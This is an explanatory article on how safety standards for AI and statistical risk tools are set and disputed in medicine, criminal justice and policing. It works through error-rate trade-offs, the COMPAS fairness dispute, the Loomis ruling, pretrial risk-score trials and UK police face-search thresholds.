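# Ethics of AI in healthcare, criminal justice and finance: disputes over what counts as safe

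## What a safety criterion is and how it is measured

Hospitals, courts, police forces, insurers, banks and welfare offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide what happens to individual people. A typical system estimates how likely something is, such as whether a borrower will repay, and a person or a rule turns the estimate into a decision to lend or refuse. Some of these systems are recent machine learning models, but many are simpler. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on the tools courts use, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that most of these tools still rest on classical statistics, sometimes little more than a weighted checklist of age and criminal record. Both kinds of system raise the ethical question of how good a system has to be before anyone may use it on people. A safety criterion is a stated standard that answers this question, and a system must meet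 it before or during use.

ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write technical standards, define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so something can be safe and still carry some risk. They define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Both definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), their guide for committees that draft standards. An earlier edition, *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), describes estimating the probability and severity of a harm as science, and deciding whether the risk is acceptable as a social judgement. That judgement can change as society does.

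### Failing a standard and disputing one

Sometimes the parties settle the social judgement first. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, and IDx-DR is a system that looks for it in photographs of the eye without a doctor reading them. The researchers discussed the passing thresholds with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the trial results came in. The system had to catch more than 85% of patients with more than mild disease and clear more than 82.5% of patients without it. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, reported that it caught 87.2% and cleared 90.7%, and the FDA authorised it. The result can still be disputed because the 95% confidence interval for the first figure extends down to 81.8%, below the 85% threshold, but that dispute is about evidence and a larger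 trial could settle it.

The eight cases below are disputes over the safety standard. The parties often disagree about the facts too, but more data alone would not settle the disputes, because they also disagree about which quantity should have a threshold or where that threshold should be. A company can correctly show that its system meets one standard while its critics correctly show that it fails another.

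### From a score to a decision

A risk score is a number that a system assigns to a person to predict how likely some outcome is. Before the score can lead to a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system or its user acts, and the action to take.

In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Robert Long (2020) uses a thought experiment to separate prediction from decision. He imagines a score for the chance that police will arrest a defendant again. A court could use the score to jail high scorers, or a government could use it to send them money. The predictions and mistakes would be the same, but a person wrongly flagged would be jailed under one scheme and paid under the other. How many such mistakes are acceptable depends on how the score is used, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold "a normative rather than an empirical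 matter".

### One thousand people

The numbers in this table are invented. A court releases 1,000 people awaiting trial, a system scores each from 1 to 10, and the court waits to see whom the police arrest again.

| Score | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| 5 to 7 | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| 1 to 4 | 40 | 560 | 600 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group in which the predicted outcome occurs, here 200 in 1,000, or 20%. With the threshold at 7, the system flags the 240 people in the top row. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are flagged (120 of 800, or 15%). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who are not flagged (80 of 200, or 40%). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome (120 of 240, or 50%).

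People often confuse the false positive rate with the positive predictive value because both depend on the same 120 wrongly flagged people. Those 120 are 15% of everyone the police did not arrest and 50% of everyone the system flagged, so a vendor who quotes the 15% and a critic who quotes the 50% are describing the same mistakes.

Lowering the threshold to 4 makes the system flag the middle row as well. This halves the false negative rate to 20%, but it doubles the false positive rate to 30% and lowers the positive predictive value to 40%. The lower threshold catches 40 more people and wrongly flags 120 more, so it makes sense only if missing one rearrest is at least three times as bad as wrongly flagging one person, which a court cannot determine from the table.

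Real scores behave the same way. *Algorithmic Fairness*, a teaching notebook from Elements of Data Science, analyzes data on 7,214 Florida defendants and their scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending. Raising the threshold from 1 to 4 cuts the false positive rate from 71.4% to 32.3% but increases the false negative rate from 9.5% to 37.4%.

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, does not show this trade-off. With the threshold at 7, the invented system classifies 800 of 1,000 people correctly, but so would a system that flagged nobody. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not determine where to set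 the threshold. For six tools that courts use before trial, one review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, which is better than chance but far from perfect.

When a condition is rare, most of the people a model flags can turn out not to have it, even if the model's false positive rate is low. Hundreds of US hospitals run the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested its second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, setting the threshold in each so that the model caught 60% of cases. At MetroHealth in Cleveland the false positive rate was only 4%, but four in five flagged visits involved no sepsis, because sepsis occurred in fewer than 2% of all visits. The positive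 predictive value, the share of flagged visits that did involve sepsis, was between 13% and 26% across the four systems. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a hospital that used another hospital's threshold could get a quite different mix of false alarms and missed cases.

A model's measured performance also depends on the unit counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the same model had a positive predictive value of 14.5% when counting hospital stays and about 4% when counting every score it produced during them.

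### Calibration

Disputes about fairness between groups bring in one more property. A score is calibrated if people given the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. (Statisticians also use the word for a score whose stated probabilities come true, so that about one in ten people with a 10% risk have the outcome.)

A score can be calibrated and still have different positive predictive values for different groups. Suppose the 1,000 people belong to two groups, A and B, and that in both groups police rearrest half of the people in the top row and a quarter of those in the middle row. The score is then calibrated above 4, because people in the same score band have the same rearrest rate whichever group they belong to. With the threshold still at 4, the system flags 200 people from each group. Group A has 160 in the top row and 40 in the middle, while group B has 80 and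 120. Police rearrest 90 of those flagged in A and 70 in B, so the positive predictive values are 45% and 35%. The values differ because positive predictive value averages over everyone above the threshold, and more of A's flagged members are in the top row.

In the Florida data, COMPAS scores are close to calibrated between Black and white defendants, yet Elements of Data Science reports positive predictive values of 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The argument over COMPAS is about the conflict between calibration and equal false positive and false negative rates, which arises whenever base rates differ between groups.

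### What the data leave out

A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but its records show only whom the police arrested or prosecutors charged. Rearrest is a proxy, something measurable used in place of what one cares about. Whether a crime leads to a charge depends on where police patrol, whether witnesses cooperate and whom prosecutors choose to pursue. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will have more rearrests for the same amount of crime. A model trained on those rearrests will learn the pattern, and the next year's arrests will seem to confirm its predictions. Error rates computed from rearrests cannot expose this problem, because they check predictions learned from rearrests against more rearrests. For this reason, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that predict missed court dates, which depend less on policing.

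The invented court released everybody, which real courts do not do. Nobody observes whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended, or whether a refused borrower would have repaid. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. For a real court, much of the table's top row would be blank, and the false positive rate could only be guessed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing a credit model only on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of its accuracy and fairness among all applicants.

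Lenders often fill the gap with "reject inference", a family of methods that estimate what rejected applicants would have done, for example by extrapolating from accepted ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes these methods. The simplest version assumes that people with the same file would behave the same way. It fails when the judge or loan officer acted on information that was not in the file.

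A 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss at length, used differences between judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Cases reached judges at random, and some judges released far more people than others, so the people released by lenient judges could stand in for similar people jailed by strict ones. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers could only try a range of assumptions. The researchers estimated from a simulation that an algorithm could cut "crime" (in this study mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

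### Review, explanation and appeal

Other criteria concern procedure rather than accuracy. Human review means a person checks a system's output before it takes effect. An explanation gives the affected person the reasons for a decision, and an appeal gives them a way to get it changed. A bank can act wrongly by refusing a loan without giving a reason, even if the refusal itself is correct.

Of these, human review has attracted the most regulation. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for the uses it classes as high-risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful when it improves the decisions and is more than a formality. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), cites EU guidelines under which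 a decision is still solely automated if an organisation routinely applies a machine's output and nobody influences the result. Overseers also need the power to change how a system is used. When the UK exams regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no authority to change how the regulator applied it.

Even a reviewer with full authority to overrule an AI system may not do so, because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms next to suggestions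 that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product was simulated, and the first ten suggestions were always right in order to build trust, so the size of the drop may not be the same in a clinic.

Training does not seem to stop physicians from deferring to wrong AI recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Physicians whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 14 percentage points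 lower than those whose recommendations had no planted errors. Some of that gap may come from losing correct advice rather than deferring to wrong advice, since no group worked without AI. Warnings can recover part of the gap. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, accuracy figures and a traffic-light rating beside each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points.

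In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment on finance and hiring with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants who received AI advice were as likely to follow a model that favoured men and Germans as one built without gender and nationality. The fairer model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and participants adjusted its advice to suit their own preferences.

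Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, by contrast, find no sign of over-reliance among judges in court. In Virginia, judges used risk scores less over time. The first randomised trial in a real court covered 1,891 cases. Judges followed the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor pretrial score, 70% of the time, and their errors did not differ measurably from those in cases without it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers a partial reason for such mixed results. Nine of the studies it gathered found automation bias and four did not, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The mammogram experiment does not fit that pattern well. For now, a criterion that requires a human reviewer but nothing more leaves open what the reviewer will do.

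### High stakes and five questions

A field is high-stakes when a system can cause serious, hard-to-reverse harm to people who did not choose it. Nobody can give back a month in jail, and a patient whom a system wrongly reassures may lose the chance to be treated in time. ISO/IEC counts the possibility of avoiding or limiting harm as part of the risk, and in these fields that possibility is often small. The court, insurer or bank chose the system, and the EDPS notes that the people affected may not know it exists.

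*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law paper, argues that choosing to predict at all, choosing what to predict and choosing how to measure accuracy are all value judgements. Five questions bring those judgements into the open in each case:

1. What does the system predict, and how far is that from what its users care about?
2. Which errors count, and how much worse is one kind than another?
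3. Compared with what? IDx-DR missed about one case in eight, which sounds poor until one learns that eye doctors in earlier studies had caught between 33% and 73% of cases.
4. Who decides, both about the threshold and about the individual person?
5. Who can object, and does the objection change anything?

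## COMPAS and the risk of reoffending: which errors should be equal across groups

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a family of risk scores that courts and corrections departments in the United States use to estimate who will reoffend. The company equivant, called Northpointe when the dispute over the tool began, sells it. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica, reported that the scores come from 137 questions. Defendants answer some, and the rest are filled in from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions. Northpointe told the reporters that the formula includes education and employment, but kept the calculation secret.

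The disputed COMPAS score runs from 1 to 10 and predicts a new offence within two years. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin judges have seen it at sentencing, and the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS* page describes a tool that informs decisions from arrest to final discharge.

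### Two readings of the same Florida data

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters tested the score. They got scores for 18,610 people from the Broward County sheriff through a public records request and kept the 11,757 people scored before trial. They searched court records up to 1 April 2016 for later charges, matching people by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. The reporters defined reoffending as a new offence that led to a jail booking within two years, which excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They took the two-year period from Northpointe's user guide.

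This left 7,214 people with enough follow-up. The reporters counted a medium or high score as a flag, again because Northpointe's guide said supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones. The table gives the results for the two largest groups. The first two percentages follow from ProPublica's published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
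| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the false positive and false negative rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. When only scores of 8 to 10 counted as a flag, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not reoffend. The article opened with two people from Broward County. COMPAS rated Brisha Borden, who is Black, as high risk and Vernon Prater, who is white, as low risk. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking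 into a warehouse.

Northpointe replied by citing the last row of the table, which shows that flagged defendants of both races reoffended at about the same rate. Researchers call this property predictive parity. Three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also defended the tool by showing that it was calibrated. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in the same county, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. A judge therefore has no reason to read a 7 differently according to the defendant's race, and this was what the company meant by a fair score.

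Both sides used a dataset with an error that nobody noticed for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had required two years of follow-up only for defendants who had not reoffended. Records for anyone scored after 1 April 2014 covered less than two years, so ProPublica dropped the non-reoffenders in this group but kept the reoffenders. As a result, the dataset contained 998 reoffenders too many. Removing them lowers the share of all defendants who reoffended from 45.1% to 36.2%.

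The mistake affects Northpointe's measure, positive predictive value, more than it affects ProPublica's. The false positive rates stay at 45% and 23% because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, whose data the mistake did not affect. The false negative rates hardly change either, because the extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the others. But the positive predictive values drop from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. This means that nearly half of the people COMPAS flagged in Broward County did not reoffend within two years, and that the gap between the races is six points rather than four. Northpointe used ProPublica's file for its reply and also missed the error.

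### Why the two measures conflict

The corrected file still has different base rates, 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this difference is enough to produce the dispute. Her result is an identity, a formula that holds for any score and any threshold:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

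Here p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. The equation takes three steps to derive.

1. In a group of N people, pN will reoffend. The score catches all of them except the share FNR, so the number of correctly flagged people is (1 − FNR) × pN.
2. Of everyone flagged, a share PPV reoffends and a share 1 − PPV does not. For each correctly flagged person there are therefore (1 − PPV) / PPV wrongly flagged ones. Multiplying this by the number in step 1 gives the number of false positives.
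3. The false positive rate divides that number by the people who will not reoffend, of whom there are (1 − p)N. The N cancels and the formula remains.

Take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 30%. Suppose that in both groups 60% of the people the score flags go on to reoffend (a PPV of 0.6) and the score misses 40% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.4). In the first group 500 people reoffend and the score flags 300 of them. With a PPV of 0.6, it must have flagged 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 500 who do not reoffend. In the second group 300 people reoffend and the score flags 180 of them. It must have flagged 300 people in total, 120 of them wrongly, which is about 17% of the 700 who do not reoffend. The score performs equally well in both groups by Northpointe's measure, but people who do not reoffend are wrongly flagged at more than twice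 the rate in the first group.

A court could insist on closing that gap, but the identity limits the ways to do it. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 17% while keeping the PPV at 0.6 would mean missing about 74% of that group's reoffenders, against 40% in the second group. Raising the second group's false positive rate to 40% is impossible at that PPV, since even a score that caught every reoffender there would have a rate of only 29%. The court could instead give up predictive parity and set both error rates at 40% in each group. A flagged person would then have a 60% chance of reoffending in the first group and a 39% chance in the second.

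*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a parallel result that needs no threshold. It treats the score as a probability and sets three conditions. The score must be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend. The average score of people who go on to reoffend must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who do not. A score can satisfy all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect.

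Suppose that in both groups the average score is x among people who will not reoffend and y among people who will. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, the share of people who will reoffend, so p = (1 − p)x + py. Only one value of p solves this equation, so both groups must have the same base rate. The exception is a score that never makes a mistake, with x = 0 and y = 1, for which any p works.

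Neither exception helps a court much. No court can predict reoffending perfectly, and with equal base rates the easiest way to meet all three conditions is to give everybody the same score, which is useless. Settling for approximately meeting the conditions does not help either, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close only when the data come close to one of the exceptions. Neither proof depends on software, so a judge who estimated risk by instinct would face the same conflict, though the judge's error rates would be harder to compute.

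### The case for each measure

The mathematics shows that COMPAS cannot meet every fairness criterion at once, but it does not settle which to give up. The argument for equal error rates is that someone who would not have reoffended has done nothing to deserve a higher score than a similar person of another race, and a higher false positive rate exposes that person's whole group to a greater risk of undeserved jail. Chouldechova shows that if every flagged defendant gets the same extra penalty, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend is that penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With the Broward rates and an invented penalty of 30 extra days in jail, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend about six days longer in jail on average than their white counterparts.

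Corbett-Davies and his co-authors estimated what would be lost by removing that difference. Using data on 3,377 Broward defendants, they built their own model of violent reoffending, which ranked people slightly better than COMPAS did. They then supposed that the county would detain the riskiest 30%. With a single threshold for everybody, the county would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who would not have committed a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

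Equal false positive rates require a different risk threshold for each race, so the court has to release some Black defendants whose estimated risk is higher than that of white defendants it detains. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that released defendants would commit 7% more violent crime than under a single threshold, and that 14% of the people in jail would be low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. Detaining equal shares of each race would raise these figures to 9% and 17%.

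These percentages come from one county and one model, and they hold the jail population fixed. A county willing to detain fewer people, or to pay for supervision instead, would face different choices. The more durable objection is that under the two thresholds, two defendants with the same record and the same estimated risk could get different decisions because of their race, which is plainly disparate treatment. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors also show that unequal error rates are weak evidence of unequal treatment. An error rate averages over everyone in a group, so a group with more people far above the threshold will have a higher false positive rate even when the court holds each person to the same standard. That can happen even if the two groups have the same base rate.

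Calibrated scores can also discriminate if their maker leaves out information about one group. In an example from the same paper, 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and an official who wants to free every white defendant detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. The official uses arrest records to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated, since 20% of the people scored at 20% reoffend whatever their race, yet the official detains the riskiest Black defendants and no white ones. A court that cannot see how a vendor built a score cannot rule out this kind of discrimination from the scores and outcomes alone.

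COMPAS also fails the calibration test for women, a group that got less attention. ProPublica found that 61% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with only 48% of women with the same score. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

A deeper objection to all of these measures is that they rely on arrests and charges, which are only a proxy for crime. Suppose that 60% of both Black and white defendants commit a new crime, and that police catch 85% of the Black offenders and 65% of the white ones. Recorded reoffending would then be 51% and 39%, the same as in ProPublica's data, and the whole difference would come from policing. These offending and catch rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. But if police do catch a larger share of Black offenders, a score of 7 would mean the same chance of arrest for both races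 and a lower chance of crime for Black defendants.

This weakens Northpointe's defence most, because that defence rests on equal scores having equal meanings, but it also weakens ProPublica's measure. A white defendant who reoffends without getting caught counts as someone who did not reoffend, so the false positive rates are wrong too, and a court that equalised them could still make unequal mistakes about who commits crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' estimate of the harm from equalising error rates has the same flaw, although they counted only arrests for violent crime.

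Even with perfect records, someone would have to choose the threshold. Some of ProPublica's critics said it should have counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk. Chouldechova answers that the error rates are unequal at that threshold too, and that such a high threshold is hard to square with research on what courts want. In that research, missing a reoffender is estimated to be between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone.

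### What the Wisconsin court allowed

A court had the chance to rule on COMPAS within weeks of ProPublica's article. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, maintained that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he drove it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and no contest to a charge of taking the car, and the judge, who had seen his COMPAS scores, sentenced him to six years. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the formula was secret and he could not examine how it produced the scores, and partly because it took account of his sex. His expert witness testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment.

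In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the questions and answers on his report for mistakes and that the sentencing judge had other, independent grounds. But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* lists the permitted uses: finding people bound for prison who could safely get an alternative, judging whether someone can be supervised in the community, and setting the terms of probation.

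Those uses are hard to keep separate. A judge who decides that a defendant is too risky for supervision in the community has nearly decided on prison, and only the judge knows how much the score contributed. The court relied on explanation to keep the uses separate. Judges must give other reasons for the sentence, and according to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), the scores must come with written warnings about their limitations. The court's opinion cited ProPublica's study of Broward County.

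The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not choose between equal error rates and calibration, but it did favor accuracy when it allowed the score to consider sex (MPR News, *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender*, 2016). The Broward figures show that a score that ignored sex would overstate women's risk. Courts would probably not accept the same reasoning for race.

Under the ruling, defendants can correct a wrong answer or a wrongly recorded conviction on the form, and can ask the judge to give the score little weight, but they cannot see how the formula weighs each answer. A defendant might learn that being out of work raised the score, but not whether it did so by one point or four. EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page from an American privacy campaign group, reports that defence advocates want more transparent methods for this reason, and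 that many places adopted COMPAS and similar tools before testing them on their own population. equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* presents the decision to customers as an endorsement, quoting the holding that a judge may consider the score "if used properly". The ruling binds only Wisconsin, but Lu (2025), writing in a Princeton student law journal, treats it as the foundation for a field with few other precedents.

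### Do scores change what happens to defendants?

Much of the argument over COMPAS assumes that a score changes decisions and that better decisions reduce crime or jailing. The bail simulation described in the previous section estimated large gains, but it replaced judges with an algorithm. In real courts, judges see the score and can ignore it. Several research teams have now tested that arrangement in randomised trials, though none used COMPAS. The best evidence concerns the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), also described in the previous section, which Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid researchers to develop. Its nine factors are public and consist of age and eight facts about criminal history. A second step combines the scores with local policy to recommend release or cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit to get out of jail.

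In Dane County, Wisconsin, a research team based at Harvard withheld the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a random half of first hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed the defendants for two years. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The court officials who decide on bail responded to the score. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, officials released 45% without cash bail when they could see the score and 58% when they could not. But across all defendants, 28% of those whose scores were shown and 27% of those whose scores were withheld faced new criminal charges or arrests while their cases were open, a difference easily explained by chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial disparities did not differ measurably between the two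 groups either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, both tentative. The PSA may have ranked people badly in Dane County, where defendants with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Or bail itself may have had little effect, since the researchers estimated that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on whether they had to pay. If that is right, even an excellent score could not have helped much, because the bail decision had little effect on crime. The decision could still matter a great deal to a defendant who could not pay.

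The previous section's finding from 1,891 cases, that errors did not differ measurably with and without the score, comes from this trial's interim data. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used the random assignment to avoid part of the selective labels problem. The two halves of the trial contain, on average, the same number of people who would offend if released, so a difference in offences among those released shows a difference in mistakes.

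The same researchers tested what would have happened if the county had followed the PSA automatically. The PSA's recommendations were harsher than officials' own decisions. In hearings without the score, it would have recommended cash bail for 37% of defendants, while officials imposed it on 25%. Following it automatically would have produced more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime, mostly by requiring bail from people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model's decisions were also worse than the officials'. Officials overrode the PSA in about a quarter of the cases where they saw it, and these results suggest that their overrides did more good than harm, at least if unnecessary bail and mistaken leniency count equally.

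A randomised trial in Utah makes the Dane County result harder to generalise. Utah judges work alone at a screen and decide on bail from the charges, a police officer's statement and whatever records they look up. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 first arrests from the trial, which covered four counties. The judges were much harsher than the PSA. Without it, they imposed cash bail where it would have recommended release in 52.7% of cases, and with it, they did so in 46.1%. The reverse, release where the PSA would not have recommended it, happened in only about 5% of cases. The same instrument therefore recommended more bail than officials wanted in Wisconsin and less than judges wanted in Utah, and in both places it moved some decisions towards its recommendation.

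Whether the change in Utah was an improvement depends on how heavy a burden one thinks cash bail places on the people who have to pay it. Imai and colleagues compared decisions using many different weights for that burden, and the more weight they gave it, the more often the comparison favored decisions made with the PSA. They also conclude that a score like the PSA or COMPAS estimates what a defendant will do if released, but not whether bail would change it. Bail might prevent a crime by one person and make no difference to another with the same high score, or even make things worse. The paper proposes scores that account for what a defendant would do both with and without bail, but does not build one. Such a score would need good evidence on how people respond to bail, which is scarcer than arrest records.

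Older trials of other tools had better results where the score came with a change in procedure. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a Virginia trial in which randomly chosen pretrial agencies adopted supervision guidelines based on a risk score. Defendants at those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released, and those released were less risky on average. A trial in Philadelphia found that a score let the probation department reduce the burden on people under supervision without a significant rise in reoffending. The results may also depend on who makes the decisions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges with different biases in how they respond to a score, and examined how much those biases would change the trial's estimated effects.

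Courts have kept using the tools. Lu cites a count of more than 60 US jurisdictions that use risk scores before trial, and dozens use the PSA. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections said in a recent report that it still assesses people with COMPAS from the day they enter custody. Some places now check the scores locally. In *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (January 2025), Zottola, Desmarais and Chen recommended limits on the use of the PSA's score for missed court dates. They also asked the county to clarify when officials may override the tool and to track what happens when they do.

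## Face searches by British police: where to set the match threshold

British police use facial recognition to identify people in images of crimes. The software estimates how alike two faces are, and the police set a threshold for how alike they must be before it suggests a match. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the software suggested wrong people more often when searching for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They raised the threshold, got far fewer suggestions, and lowered it again the next month. Police and their critics still disagree about how much a wrong suggestion matters when an officer is supposed to check it.

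### How a search works

Forces across the UK share records through the Police National Database, which the government set up after the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham in 2002. The database has offered face searches since 2013 and now uses software from Cognitec. According to the government's *Summary* (2025) of a laboratory test of that software, there are about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that these include photographs of many people who were never charged with a crime.

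A search has five steps:

1. An investigator obtains an image of an unknown person, often from a security camera, phone, doorbell or social media account.
2. A trained operator uploads the image. The software measures the face, compares it with the custody photographs and gives each photograph a similarity score.
3. The software drops every photograph that scores below the threshold and lists the rest as candidates, most similar first. If no photograph scores high enough, the list is empty.
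4. The operator looks at the candidates and decides whether any of them is the person in the image.
5. If the operator sees a match, an investigating officer checks it and looks for other evidence before acting on it.

Police guidance treats a match as intelligence to follow up, not as evidence. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites the police inspectorate's count of 291,341 police face searches in the year to March 2026. Of those, 74% returned at least one possible match, though a possible match may be the wrong person.

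### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, and published the results in December 2025. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how researchers mixed photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets with about 180,000 custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, London's main force. They took roughly 30,000 custody photographs each of Asian, Black and white women and men. They then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in this database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph was not.

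When the volunteer was in the database and the researchers set no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even when the person is not in the database. The researchers therefore also measured the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that return at least one candidate.

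| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, white | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

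Most public discussion of the test uses the rates at a threshold of 0.80. At that threshold, 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database would produce a wrong candidate less than once on average for white people, 40 times for Asian people and 55 times for Black people. Among Black people, the rate is much higher for women (99 per 1,000 searches) than for men (4 per 1,000).

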